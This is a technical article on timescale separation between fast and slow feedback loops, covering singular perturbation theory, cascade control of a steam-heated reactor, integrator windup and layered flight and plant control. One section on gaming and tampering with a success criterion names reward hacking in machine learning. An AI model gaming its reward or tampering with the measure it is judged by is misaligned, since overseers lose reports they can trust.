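# Timescale separation between fast and slow optimisation loops

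## Fast and slow loops, and why the slow one sets the target

Timescale separation means that two coupled processes run at such different speeds that an engineer can treat each one almost as if it ran alone. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems by feedback, relies on it heavily. In the most common arrangement, a *fast loop*, or inner loop, repeatedly measures the system, compares it with a target and acts, while a *slow loop*, or outer loop, sets the target. With cruise control, for example, the driver picks a speed every few minutes, and the controller adjusts the engine many times a second to hold it. The same arrangement occurs in chemical plants, central banks, hospital administration and the training of neural networks.

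### The parts of a loop

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares the reading with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. A room thermostat does this with a thermometer, a dial and a switch on the boiler. The desired value, say 20°C, is the *target* (engineers say setpoint), and the difference is the error. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the quantity away from its target, such as an open window for the thermostat or a hill for a car's cruise control. The loop doesn't have to predict disturbances, because it responds to their effect on the reading.

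A simple system approaches a new steady value more and more slowly as it gets closer. Its *time constant* is the time it takes to cover about 63% of the distance, and after three time constants it has covered about 95%. The *timescale ratio* is the slow loop's time constant, or the interval between its updates, divided by the fast loop's time constant. If a room has a time constant of 20 minutes and someone adjusts its thermostat every ten hours, the ratio is 30.

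Whether a thermostat works well depends on the number on the dial, the thermometer that supplies the reading, and the rule that turns the two into a verdict (here, that a smaller gap between them is better). Together these make up the *success criterion*, and changing any one of them changes the verdict. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees high has the same effect on the boiler as a dial set two degrees lower.

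An optimisation loop fits the same description. Gradient descent, the standard method for making a cost smaller, measures the slope of the cost at the current setting, takes a step downhill and measures again. The slope plays the part of the error, and a slope of zero is the target. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, connect this procedure directly to a physical plant. Their plant has an adjustable input u and a measurable output y, and a cost function Φ(y) scores the output. The controller changes the input according to

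du/dt = −ε ∇h(u)ᵀ ∇Φ(y)ᵀ

where h(u) is the output at which the plant settles if u stays put, ∇ stands for a slope, and ε sets the controller's speed. Because the formula contains the measured output and not a predicted one, an unknown constant disturbance in the output does no harm: wherever the system comes to rest, the slope of the actual cost is zero. Nobody has to supply a setpoint, since the cost function has taken over the job of the dial. Here the optimiser is the slow loop and the plant is the fast one. It can also be the other way round, as an example below shows.

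### Freezing the slow variable

The mathematics of two speeds goes by the name of singular perturbation theory. Write x for the slow variable and z for the fast one:

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

with ε a small positive number. Dividing the lower equation by ε shows its role: z changes at the rate g/ε, so the smaller ε is, the faster z moves. Each variable appears in the other's equation, which makes the pair hard to solve as it stands.

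The approximation starts by freezing x. On the fast variable's own clock, where one unit lasts only ε units of ordinary time, x hardly moves, and z runs to a resting value that depends on where x happens to be. Call that value h(x); it is the solution of g(x, h(x)) = 0. Now put h(x) in place of z in the slow equation:

dx/dt = f(x, h(x))

This is the *reduced model*, which no longer contains z. For the thermostat, using it means planning the day's settings as if the room were always at the temperature on the dial.

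In 1952, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov published a theorem that gives conditions under which the substitution is safe. The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* contain a version with explicit error bounds. It requires f and g to be smooth with bounded derivatives, and the resting value h(x) to vary smoothly with x. The fast variable must also start close enough to h(x) for the frozen fast loop to pull it in. *Model order reduction for Linear Noise Approximation using time-scale separation (Extended Version)* (2016) verifies this condition separately before applying the theorem to the averages and variances of a noisy system. The most important condition is that the resting value is stable for every frozen x. This means that all eigenvalues of the matrix ∂g/∂z at z = h(x) must have real parts at or below some −a₀, with the same positive a₀ for all x in the region.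 After a small push, z then returns to h(x) at some guaranteed minimum rate for every x in the region.

When these conditions hold and ε is small enough, z comes within order ε of h(x) in a time of order ε|log ε| and stays there while the conditions hold. The slow variable stays within order ε of the reduced model's prediction, though the bound on this error grows with time. For discrete-time systems, *Singular Perturbation Theory for a Finite-Dimensional, Discrete-Time Chi Nonlinear System* (2019) proves a version in which the error stays of order ε at every later step if the reduced model is itself exponentially stable.

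*Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* gives a solvable example that shows the size of the error. In it, x increases at a steady rate of 1 and the fast variable z relaxes towards sin x, so that ε dz/dt = −z + sin x. After a brief initial transient, z follows the curve (sin x − ε cos x)/(1 + ε²). This is the original sine wave, very slightly flattened and delayed by about ε, the time constant of z.

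The stability condition can fail however small ε is. In another example from the same notes, the fast part has two components, which spiral in to rest at zero while x is negative. Once x is positive, zero repels them and they move around a circle of radius √x. If x drifts slowly upward through zero, the condition fails at the crossing, so widening the gap in speed does not fix a fast loop that some targets destabilise. A reduced model is still possible when the fast part ends up in a cycle. *Closeness of Solutions for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Averaging* (2018) treats such systems with a model that uses the average over the fast motion in place of h(x).

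Tikhonov's theorem guarantees that some sufficiently small ε will work, but it doesn't give a value. *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) derives a threshold for ε below which a controller designed on the reduced model alone also keeps the full system inside its safe region. In the proof, this threshold rises with the rate at which the frozen fast part settles and with the safety margin built into the reduced design. As the margin goes to zero, so does the threshold, because the margin has to absorb the error of treating z as if it had already settled.

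They checked this in two simulations. The first is a two-jointed robot arm whose motor currents form the fast part. They used the motors' electrical inductance as ε and tried ten values from 0.001 to 0.035. The arm stayed clear of its obstacles and joint limits only below a critical value. In the second simulation, the fast loop is an optimiser. A point that has to stay between 0 and 10 starts at 4 and receives a command to move downward at speed 3, while the optimiser keeps revising that command to find the nearest safe one. Solving the problem exactly at every instant keeps the point safe. They tried twenty values of ε between 0.01 and 0.3, and the running optimiser kept the point safe only at the smaller ones. At larger values it failed because it was computing safe commands for positions the point had already left.

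### Two loops worked by hand

The theorem describes what happens when the fast loop is very fast. A linear example, small enough to solve on paper, fills in the rest of the range (the arithmetic is the author's own). The fast loop moves an output z toward its target x with time constant τi:

τi dz/dt = x − z

The slow loop compares z with the value r that somebody finally wants, and adjusts x by integrating the error, which means adding it up over time, with time constant τo:

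τo dx/dt = r − z

With time measured in units of τo, this has the form given above, with ε = τi/τo, one over the timescale ratio. The fast loop is stable when x is held fixed at any value, so Tikhonov's main condition holds. The reduced model is τo dx/dt = r − x, in which x approaches r smoothly without overshoot.

The full pair behaves differently. Eliminating x leaves

τi τo d²z/dt² + τo dz/dt + z = r

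which is the equation of a damped spring, with damping ½√(τo/τi). At a damping of 1 or more, z rises to r without passing it. Below 1 it overshoots, by a fraction exp(−πd/√(1−d²)) of the step for a damping of d. The reason is easy to follow. A hasty slow loop keeps raising x for as long as z falls short of r, and z falls short partly because it has not yet had time to respond. When z does reach r, x is already above r, and z follows it up.

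Measurements in real loops also lag. Suppose the slow loop receives z through a sensor with its own lag, equal to τi. The motion then depends on the roots of the cubic τo τi² s³ + 2τo τi s² + τo s + 1 = 0. By Routh's criterion, a standard test of whether every motion dies away, the system is stable only if τo is greater than τi/2.

| Timescale ratio τo/τi | Damping without sensor lag | Overshoot without sensor lag | Overshoot with sensor lag τi |
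|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | none | none |
| 4 | 1 | none | about 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | about 16% | about 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | about 44% | unstable: the swings grow |

Without the sensor lag, this pair is stable at any ratio, though a low ratio makes it swing for longer. Adding the lag makes the pair unstable at ratios below one half and raises the ratio needed to avoid overshoot from 4 to 6.75. Delays like this are one reason process engineers' rules of thumb for the ratio include a margin.

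### Why the slow loop goes on top, and what that costs

To the fast loop, a slowly changing target is nearly constant. In the worked example, x covers only a fraction τi/τo of the remaining error during one fast time constant, or 1% when the slow time constant is 100 times the fast one. An engineer can therefore tune the fast loop without considering the slow one. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, call this approach "first stabilize, then optimize". The engineer first makes the plant settle reliably for any fixed input, then wraps an optimiser around it that is slow enough to keep the combined system stable. They point out that the alternative, designing both together, leads to stability conditions that require heavy computation for large systems. Their own speed limits are simple and need little knowledge of the plant, they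 note, but may be stricter than necessary.

The slow loop benefits from the separation because quick fluctuations average out. If z fluctuates with a period of about six fast time constants, the integrating slow loop passes on only τi/τo of the fluctuation to the target, or a tenth when τo/τi is 10. Nicoletti and Busiello (2025), in *Stochastic processes with multiple temporal scales*, derive a general form of this for noisy systems with any number of layers. Each layer settles as though the slower layers were fixed, and the faster layers affect it only through their average. In their simulations of four kinds of dynamics, this pattern already appeared when the timescales of neighbouring layers differed by a factor of ten.

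Their results also bear on which loop should set the target. When influence ran only upward, from fast layers to slow ones, the layers' momentary states were statistically independent. When it ran downward, each fast layer's state carried information about the slower layer above it. A slow layer can therefore affect a fast one from moment to moment, as setting a target requires. A slow layer controlled by a fast one, however, would still be responding to the average of many past instructions when the next arrived.

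In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an early description of a two-loop system, which he called *ultrastable*. A fast loop runs between an organism and its surroundings. A slower loop responds to a few essential variables, such as body temperature, and does nothing while they stay within limits. When one of them strays outside, the slow loop changes the fast loop's settings, at random if need be, until the variables stay within limits again. Ashby had already built a machine on this principle, the homeostat, from four linked electromechanical units. His slow loop changes how the fast loop responds, whereas a driver using cruise control changes only the target speed. In both cases the adjustments to the fast loop must be slower than the loop itself, because a new setting needs time to show its effects before it can sensibly be replaced. Neither of Ashby's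 loops adjusts the limits on the essential variables.

Because the slow loop updates rarely, the target can go stale, and the fast loop keeps pursuing it just as efficiently after it has become wrong. If the right value drifts by one unit an hour and the slow loop corrects the target fully every six hours, the fast loop is aiming up to six units off, and three on average. A larger ratio also slows the whole system. In the worked example without the sensor lag, the output covers 95% of the way to r in about 9.5 fast time constants at a ratio of 4, and in about 300 at a ratio of 100. Beyond the point where overshoot disappears, raising the ratio makes the system more tolerant of delays and noise, but slower.

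### Speed and write access

The analysis so far assumes that the fast loop cannot change its own success criterion, but the mathematics does not enforce this. For any pair of stacked loops, it therefore matters both how much faster the fast one is and who or what can change the criterion it is judged by.

Separating the loops' speeds does not determine which parts of the slow loop the fast loop can change. In the worked example at a ratio of 100, suppose a component of the fast loop can change the thermometer's calibration, adding an offset b to every reading. The slow loop then integrates r − (z + b), and the output settles at r − b. With r at 20°C and b at 5°C, the room settles at 15°C without overshoot, while the display reads 20°C. Raising the ratio to 1,000 makes the room take longer to reach 15°C but does not correct the error.

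A protected criterion doesn't make up for bad timing either. Even with the thermometer sealed and the dial locked, the temperature in the version with the sensor lag swings ever more widely at a ratio of 0.25. Hauswirth and colleagues give a subtler case in their 2021 survey. The cost is (y² − 1)², which has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1, and the plant's output oscillates before settling. Ordinary gradient descent without the plant's dynamics goes to 1. With the same cost function and starting point, gradient descent coupled to the plant goes to 1, goes to −1 or diverges, depending on the gain ε. In their 2019 paper, Hauswirth and colleagues prove that for gradient controllers of this type, the resting points of the coupled system are always points where the cost has zero slope, so the criterion determines where the system could come to rest, but whether it gets there depends on the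 speeds of the two loops.

If the fast loop can change the target x at its own pace, x is no longer slow, even if the slow loop officially runs only once a month. The equation for x gains a term of size 1/ε, so x cannot be treated as fixed while the fast loop settles, and the reduced model no longer describes the system.

Even a criterion that nobody can alter may be a poor one, because most criteria rest on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants. A thermometer on the hall wall, for example, is a proxy for the comfort of the people in the house. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target,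 it ceases to be a good measure." If the heating engineer is paid by the hall temperature, that temperature may stop being a good guide to comfort, even if it was one before.

A fast loop can score well without achieving what the criterion stands for, either by gaming or by tampering, and the two call for different responses. *Gaming* means doing this while leaving the criterion intact; in machine learning it is usually called reward hacking. A heating engineer who puts one large radiator under the hall thermometer and leaves the bedrooms cold is gaming. The dial, the thermometer and the rule are unchanged, and the reading is accurate for the hall. *Tampering* means changing the target, the measurement, the record or the judging rule. An engineer who recalibrates the thermometer to read five degrees high, or who edits the log, is tampering. Neither requires intent. A plumber who hung the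 radiator there for lack of space would leave the bedrooms just as cold, and an automatic process with no intentions can game or tamper.

Locks, seals and separate custody of the record protect against tampering but not gaming. Addressing gaming requires a better proxy, or a slow loop that detects the cold bedrooms and revises the criterion. At a timescale ratio of 100, the fast loop has a hundred of its own time constants to optimise the same proxy before the slow loop has properly responded. The near-constant target makes the fast loop easy to stabilise, but it also gives the loop a long time to reach states where the proxy and the purpose diverge.

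## A chemical reactor with two temperature controllers

Process engineers call a pair of loops *cascade control* when one controller's output is the other's target. A standard example is a reactor heated by steam. The steam flows into a jacket, a hollow shell around the vessel, and its heat passes through the vessel wall into the product. One controller compares the product temperature with the value the operator has chosen and sets a target temperature for the jacket. The other measures the jacket temperature and moves the steam valve to hold the jacket at that target. The product loop is slow because a vessel full of liquid takes a long time to warm, while the jacket loop is fast. In a simpler plant, there is no jacket controller and the product controller moves the valve directly.

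### One drop in steam pressure

The extra controller is most useful when the steam supply fluctuates. *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control* (Franks and Worley, 1956) gives main time constants of 3.2 minutes for the jacket and 10 minutes for the product in a working reactor of this kind. Suppose the steam pressure suddenly drops by enough that both jacket and product would eventually cool by 10°C if the valve stayed where it was. Going by those two time constants alone, the jacket cools by 2.7°C in the first minute and the product by 0.14°C. The product takes just over three minutes to cool by 1°C, and by then the jacket has cooled by about 6°C.

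With a single controller, the valve hardly moves at first, because the product reading has hardly changed. When the controller opens the valve further, the product keeps cooling while the extra steam reheats the jacket. Turning up the controller's gain, so that it reacts strongly to a change of a tenth of a degree, doesn't solve this. The extra heat still arrives minutes late, perhaps when the product no longer needs it, and the temperature starts to swing.

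With two controllers, the jacket reading drops within seconds and the jacket controller opens the valve. If that loop is fast enough, the jacket returns to its target before the product changes noticeably. If it is only slightly faster than the product loop, the product controller also responds to the dip and changes the jacket target, even though the jacket controller is already correcting the fault. The workshop slides *Cascade control* (Forsman and Skogestad, 2025) describe this in a plant where a drop in water pressure upsets the concentration of a slurry. The concentration swings one way and then the other because the slow controller changes the fast controller's target unnecessarily.

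An error in the product thermometer matters much more than the same error in the jacket thermometer. If the jacket thermometer starts to read 5°C high, the jacket controller holds the jacket 5°C too cold. The product cools, and the product controller raises the jacket target until the product is right again. The slow loop can correct this error because it measures the product temperature separately. Nothing corrects an error in the product thermometer, so if it reads 5°C high, the product stays 5°C too cold, like the room with the miscalibrated thermostat. An error in the jacket thermometer can still do harm where engineers have capped the jacket target to protect the product from hot walls. If the cap is 120°C and the thermometer reads 5°C low, the wall can reach 125°C. The extra sensor can also fail. Forsman and Skogestad point out that when a tank's level controller sets the target of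 a flow controller, a failed flow sensor leaves the operator unable to control the level.

### Franks and Worley's simulation

Earlier articles on cascade control had mostly described particular applications, and engineers had little information about how much better it was than a single loop. Franks and Worley, who worked for the instrument maker Minneapolis-Honeywell, measured the difference on an analogue computer, in which voltages follow the same equations as the temperatures in a plant.

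The simulated process was a chain of five lags. The part inside the fast loop had a fixed main lag of 10 seconds and two fixed minor lags of 1 second each. The part outside it had a main lag of 0, 2, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 100 seconds, and a minor lag a tenth as long. This gave ratios of outer to inner main lag of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 10. The simulations compared a single controller with a cascaded pair at each ratio. All the controllers responded to the present error, its sum over time and the measurement's rate of change.

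They scored each run by the integral of time multiplied by absolute error, or ITAE:

ITAE = ∫ t |e| dt

where e is the difference between actual and desired output and t is the time since the disturbance began. A small error that drags on therefore counts heavily. For each disturbance they adjusted the controllers until the score was as low as they could get it, which generally took 40 to 50 runs.

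| Disturbance | Where the cascade helped most | Advantage in the reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% change in the final target | 5 times better at a ratio of 1, falling to 3 times at a ratio of 10 | 3.6 times |
| 5% disturbance outside the fast loop | at a ratio of 1 | 7.4 times |
| 20% disturbance inside the fast loop | 2,000 times better at a ratio of 10 | 400 times |
| Start-up, a 70% change in target | about equal to a single loop throughout | not given |

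ITAE weights the error by time, so it changes with the square of the error's duration. An error curve of the same shape, but a twentieth as high and a tenth as long, has an ITAE 2,000 times lower. The figure of 2,000 therefore doesn't mean that the temperature swings were 2,000 times smaller.

When the disturbance enters inside the fast loop, a longer outer lag makes the single controller perform worse, because it measures only at the end of the process. The cascaded pair performs better as the outer lag grows, because the fast loop removes most of the disturbance and the long lag smooths out the rest. A change in the final target must pass through both parts of the process, and the fast loop can speed up only the inner one. If the outer part is ten times slower, it causes most of the delay, so cascading helps less.

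At a ratio of 0 there is no outer part, so both controllers act on the same process. In this case, Franks and Worley found that two controllers handled target changes no better than one, and that a single controller was better for a disturbance outside the fast loop. They had to lower the slow controller's gain to keep the pair stable, which made that controller sluggish.

The best ratio therefore depends on where the disturbance enters. When engineers expect frequent target changes, Franks and Worley recommend placing the inner sensor where it divides the lags equally. If most disturbances come from the steam supply, they recommend placing the sensor as close to it as possible, which shortens the inner lag and raises the ratio.

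For their reactor example, they found the jacket's lags, 3.2 and 0.4 minutes, from the response to a sudden change of the steam valve. The response of the product temperature to an added charge gave lags of 10 and 0.65 minutes. The ratio of the main lags is about 3, and the right-hand column of the table shows what their curves predict for that ratio. In this example, a disturbance outside the fast loop is a change in the mass of product, and a disturbance inside it is a change in the steam supply.

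The order of those three gains is more reliable than their size. Franks and Worley retuned the controllers for each disturbance, so a real reactor with one fixed set of tunings would not get the best of all three. Their process also had no dead time, which is the delay between a valve moving and its first effect, and they list this among the topics for further study. They warn that the approximations could outweigh the predicted benefit in marginal cases, and that a plant may not save enough to pay for the second controller.

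### Equipment lags and loop speeds

Franks and Worley's ratio compares the lags of the equipment, as they would be with no controller running. The timescale ratio that matters for stability compares the time constants of the loops with their controllers switched on, which engineers call closed-loop time constants. A controller changes the speed of what it controls. For a process with one lag τ and gain k, under a controller that acts in proportion to the error with gain K, the closed-loop time constant is

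τ / (1 + kK)

If kK is 7, a jacket with a lag of 3.2 minutes responds to its target with a time constant of 0.4 minutes. The reactor's timescale ratio therefore depends on how an engineer tunes it.

Delay limits how fast a control loop can be. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, a review of industrial practice, Skogestad (2023) recommends a closed-loop time constant at least as long as the effective delay of the process. He also recommends tuning the fast controller first, closing its loop, and then tuning the slow controller, treating the fast loop as one more short delay.

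These rules can be applied to the 1956 reactor with an approximation from Skogestad's earlier work. It keeps the longest lag and counts half of the next longest and all of the shorter ones as delay. The jacket's effective delay is then half of 0.4 minutes, or 0.2 minutes, so the fastest recommended time constant for the jacket loop is also 0.2 minutes. The corresponding time constant for the product loop is about 0.73 minutes, the sum of half of 0.65 minutes, the jacket's 0.2-minute delay and the jacket loop's 0.2-minute time constant. With both loops as fast as the rules allow, the timescale ratio is 3.6. Slowing the product loop to a time constant of 2 minutes raises the ratio to 10 without changing the equipment.

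The same arithmetic shows why a cascade helps with target changes. Without the jacket controller, half of the 3.2-minute lag counts as delay, which brings the total delay to 2.65 minutes. The jacket controller therefore lets the product loop run almost four times faster. This estimate assumes controllers that ignore the rate of change. The controllers in Franks and Worley's experiment used it, which lets a single loop make up some of the difference.

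Confusing equipment lags with loop speeds leads to bad advice. NPTEL's *Cascade Control*, a page of Indian university course material, states that a cascade has little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster than the outer one. Franks and Worley's result contradicts this, because the advantage for target changes was largest when the lags were equal. An inner process can be as slow as the outer one and still respond quickly with a good controller. NPTEL's more specific warning about long dead time in the inner process fits better with the arithmetic above, because tuning cannot remove dead time.

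### Where the range of 4 to 10 comes from

Skogestad's rule of thumb is a closed-loop timescale ratio of at least 4 and preferably 10. He gives two reasons for the minimum of 4. First, a simple fast loop gets 98.2% of the way to a new target in four of its time constants, so at a ratio of 4 it has practically settled within one time constant of the slow loop. Second, the solutions of the quadratic equation behind the previous section's damping example stop oscillating at a ratio of 4. At about 3 or less, according to Skogestad, the loops start to interact and resonate.

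The higher figure allows for changes in the equipment. If the inner process responds less strongly than it did when the engineer tuned the fast loop, that loop slows down. If the outer process responds more strongly, the slow loop speeds up. Both changes narrow the gap. In simple loops the time constant is inversely proportional to the strength of the process's response, called its gain. If the inner gain falls by a third and the outer gain rises by half, a ratio of 10 drops to 4.4, and a ratio of 4 drops to 1.8. Raising the ratio further makes the outer loop slower, and in a plant with more than two layers the slowdown multiplies with each layer.

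Other sources give similar numbers. In Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips*, the process engineer Greg McMillan describes an "unofficial cascade rule" of 4, and *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives the usual range as 3 to 10. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) requires at least 5 between the layers of an optimising controller. So does *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026), in which an airflow controller sets the target for a fan's speed. These sources show common practice, but their agreement is weak evidence for an exact value because many engineers learned the rule from the same few textbooks.

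Serious violations of the rule do show up in practice. Forsman and Skogestad plot a pair of loops in which somebody had tuned the slow controller for a time constant of 15 and the fast one for 40. The two controllers passed a disturbance back and forth, on the edge of instability.

*Tuning of cascade control systems* (Vassnes, 2024), a master's thesis that Skogestad supervised, tested the range by simulation. The main example was a tank whose level controller set the target of a flow controller. A single tuning of the level controller had to work for 36 versions of the plant, in which the inner gain doubled or fell to a quarter of its normal value, the outer gain doubled or halved, and the delays grew. The score combined the accumulated error with the total up-and-down movement of the signal. Vassnes weighted the movement by 0.564, which made the score reproduce a standard tuning rule on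 one reference plant.

For seven different plants of this type, the best timescale ratio lay between 5.5 and 14.1. When the inner gain could fall to a tenth, the best ratios rose to between 8.0 and 18.8. The temperature of a heated vessel usually settles by itself, whereas the level in a tank keeps rising as long as more flows in than out. When he tried an outer process that settles by itself, the best ratios were between 2.9 and 8.1, with four of the seven below 5.

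Vassnes concludes that 5 is a suitable lower bound for the ratio and that his results don't support an upper bound. The lower bound fits his tanks better than his self-settling processes. In all the curves he plots, though, the score worsened steeply below the best ratio and only gently above it, so an engineer who is unsure should err towards a higher ratio. Much of the spread in the best ratios comes from delay in the outer process. Tripling that delay in the tank, with the inner loop unchanged, raised the best ratio from 5.5 to 11.2. A long outer delay calls for a slow outer loop however fast the inner one is, which may be why no single upper limit emerged. Vassnes cautions that his scoring method may be valid only for the plant he built it on.

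### Removing the gap in speed

Some engineers argue that a different design removes the need for a speed gap between the loops. Brosilow and Joseph's chapter *Cascade Control*, in their textbook *Techniques of Model-Based Control*, presents "an alternate way of thinking about cascade control" that is meant to perform better. It builds on internal model control, in which the controller contains a model of the process. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) presents a more general method, which adds a term to the fast loop so that a cascade designed for loops of different speeds stays stable when both run at the same speed.

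The extra term tells the fast loop how quickly its target is moving. In the pair of equations from the previous section, where z is the fast output, x its target, r the final target and τi and τo the two time constants, the fast loop becomes

τi dz/dt = x − z + τi dx/dt

The gap between z and x now shrinks at the fast loop's rate, however x changes. If the gap starts at zero, it stays at zero, and x approaches r without overshoot at any timescale ratio, even 1 or less. In the reactor, the jacket controller would open the valve further while its target was rising, even if the jacket temperature had not fallen below the target.

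How well the cancellation works depends on how accurately the engineer knows the jacket's behaviour. With half the correct term, the pair needs a ratio of about 2.9 to avoid oscillation, compared with 4 without the term. The method also requires larger valve movements, because the jacket has to follow a rapidly changing target without lag.

Skogestad accepts that a cascade can work without the usual timescale separation, and even with the outer loop faster than the inner one, if the engineer tunes the outer controller for the inner loop's actual behaviour. He advises against this because the two tunings are then no longer independent and changes in the inner process affect the final output. His alternative is a single controller that takes both measurements and computes the valve position directly, without an inner target.

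The reactor can therefore be stable without a gap in speed between the two controllers, but the engineer then needs a better model and has to redo more of the design when the plant changes.

### When the steam valve is fully open

Everything so far assumes that the steam valve can open or close further. Suppose the steam supply is so weak that the valve is fully open, the jacket stays at 110°C, and the product remains 5°C below its target. The jacket loop is now *saturated*, meaning that it cannot respond to a higher target. Its resting value no longer depends on the slow variable, and a larger timescale ratio does not help.

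The product controller keeps raising the jacket target anyway. Suppose the target is the sum of two parts. The first is 2°C for each degree of product error. The second accumulates over time, starting at 110°C and growing by 0.2°C per minute for each degree of error. The target jumps to 120°C and then climbs by 1°C a minute. After half an hour it is 150°C, while the jacket is still at 110°C.

This is *windup*, which Smith (2010), in *Advanced Process Control*, defines as what happens when a controller's output no longer affects the variable it measures, so the integrating part drives the output to a limit. Limits other than a valve's can start it, and Smith mentions limits on heat transfer as a common cause.

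When the steam returns, the jacket heats up towards a target that is far too high, and the product reaches its own target while the accumulated part is still about 140°C. To bring the accumulated part back to 110°C, the product has to overshoot its target by as many degree-minutes as it fell short, for example by 10°C for 15 minutes. Saturation also explains the start-up results in Franks and Worley's experiment. The controller output was at its limit for most of the recovery, and about 95% of the ITAE built up in that time, so a second controller could make little difference.

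The usual remedy in a cascade is *external reset feedback*, which makes the accumulated part follow the jacket's measured temperature. Writing x for the jacket target, w for the measured jacket temperature, e for the product error and v for the accumulated part, the product controller becomes

x = K e + v

τ dv/dt = w − v

While the jacket follows its target, w equals x, so the second line reduces to τ dv/dt = K e and the controller integrates the error as before. When the jacket is stuck at 110°C, v settles at 110°C. With K = 2 and a product error of 5°C, the jacket target is 120°C and stays there for as long as the shortage lasts. Once the steam returns and the product rises above its target, K e turns negative, and the jacket target soon falls below the jacket's actual temperature. The jacket controller then starts to close the valve without first having to cancel half an hour of accumulated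 error.

McMillan recommends the same connection when the inner loop is merely too slow. The connection prevents the burst of oscillations that occurs when the outer controller changes the target faster than the inner loop can respond. Skogestad describes a related scheme called tracking. It compares a controller's computed output with the value that actually reached the process, and uses the difference to correct the controller's accumulated part.

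Both schemes depend on an accurate measurement of the jacket temperature that the fast loop achieved. If a wiring or software fault sent the product controller the jacket target instead of the measured jacket temperature, w would always equal x, and the controller would wind up as if it had no protection.

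## An aircraft and a process plant: several layers in one system

Many systems need more than two loops. Engineers usually stack controllers so that each sets targets for a faster one below it, an arrangement called a *layered control architecture*. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) try to explain where the layers come from and why the same pattern appears in robots, power grids and bodies.

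### Guidance, navigation and control

The first example is the usual division of flight control into three parts. *Guidance* works out a path from the aircraft's position to its destination. *Control* moves the ailerons, steering and throttle to follow that path and keep the aircraft stable. *Navigation* estimates position, speed and attitude from accelerometers, gyroscopes and satellite signals, and guidance and control both use these estimates. Above guidance, a mission layer or a person chooses the destination.

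Control has to run fast because an unstable aircraft soon leaves its path, so it can use only formulas that a computer can evaluate very quickly. Guidance plans much further ahead and takes longer to compute. During the Apollo lunar module's landing, the guidance program ran every two seconds and the autopilot every tenth of a second, a ratio of 20. The robot arm in *Becoming a Fruit Ninja* (2026), which intercepts flying objects, has the same ratio, with a planner that runs 50 times a second and a controller that runs 1,000 times a second. Planning takes about 20 milliseconds, so the planner aims for where the object will be 20 milliseconds later. These ratios compare update intervals, not closed-loop time constants.

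An error in navigation affects both layers. If the position estimate is 100 metres too far east, control holds the aircraft 100 metres west of the planned path while the calculated tracking error is zero. Running either loop faster does not help, as with the reactor's product thermometer.

### From valves to managers

A process plant has more layers than an aircraft, and people often run the upper ones. The table follows *Supervisory control*, a set of Skogestad's lecture slides, and gives customary orders of magnitude for the intervals.

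| Layer | Task | What it passes down | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and process engineers | Decide what the plant should achieve and within what limits | Costs and constraints | Weeks |
| Real-time optimisation | Minimise feed cost plus energy cost minus product value | Targets for the variables that matter most to profit | Hours to a day |
| Supervisory control | Hold those variables at their targets | Targets for the layer below | Minutes |
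| Regulatory control | Stop levels, pressures and temperatures from drifting | Valve positions | Seconds |

Suppose a reactor produces its own heat and would run away if left alone. A regulatory controller holds its temperature by adjusting the flow of cooling water, and a supervisory controller changes the temperature target to keep the product's composition right. The supervisory controller has as many adjustments available as it would without the regulatory controller, because it sets the temperature target instead of the flow.

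Skogestad advises against replacing the layers with a single controller that minimises the economic cost and moves every valve directly, although in theory it would do at least as well. It would need a detailed dynamic model of the whole plant, run slowly, tolerate errors poorly and be expensive to maintain. It would also be hard to tune, because an engineer who wanted one temperature to respond faster could only adjust weights in the overall cost. Even the conventional stack is often incomplete. According to his slides, industry rarely uses automatic real-time optimisation, and manual control is still common.

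### One control problem cut into three

Matni and colleagues derive the layers from a single large problem. It asks for a rule u(x) that turns the system's state x into control inputs, so that the system

- achieves its goals,
- moves according to its equations, dx/dt = f(x, u(x)), and
- stays within its limits.

The example is a small wheeled robot in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Its speed and turning rate can each be at most 1. It must first come within 0.1 of the centre and then reach the top right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.9. Solving this as a single problem means choosing the route and every small steering movement together.

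They first duplicate the variables. Besides the real path x, the rewritten problem contains a planned path r and a sequence of grid cells s. It requires r to pass through the cells in s, and x to equal r at every time step. With these requirements, the problem is equivalent to the original and no easier to solve. They then remove or relax the requirements one at a time, which leaves three smaller problems.

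The decision layer works only with s. It divides the square into a 14-by-14 grid, allows moves up, down, left and right, and finds a sequence of cells that visits the centre and then the corner, assuming that the robot can carry out any sequence. The planning layer works with r. It uses the middle of each cell as a waypoint and finds a smooth path that stays within half a cell's width of it. For this it treats the robot as a point that can move in any direction at once, and it recalculates the path regularly from the robot's actual position. The tracking layer works with x and the real equations of motion. It no longer has to make x equal r, and instead minimises

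∫ (‖x − r‖² + ‖u_fb‖²) dt

where u_fb is the correction that it adds to the planned command, and each term carries a weight that the designer chooses. The requirement that the two paths agree has become a penalty on the difference between them.

Each simplification can introduce an error. In a square two units wide, a grid cell measures 0.143 across. The midpoints of the cells around the centre lie 0.101 from it, just outside the target circle, so the robot could visit the right cell and still miss the goal. A finer grid fixes this but gives the decision layer more to search.

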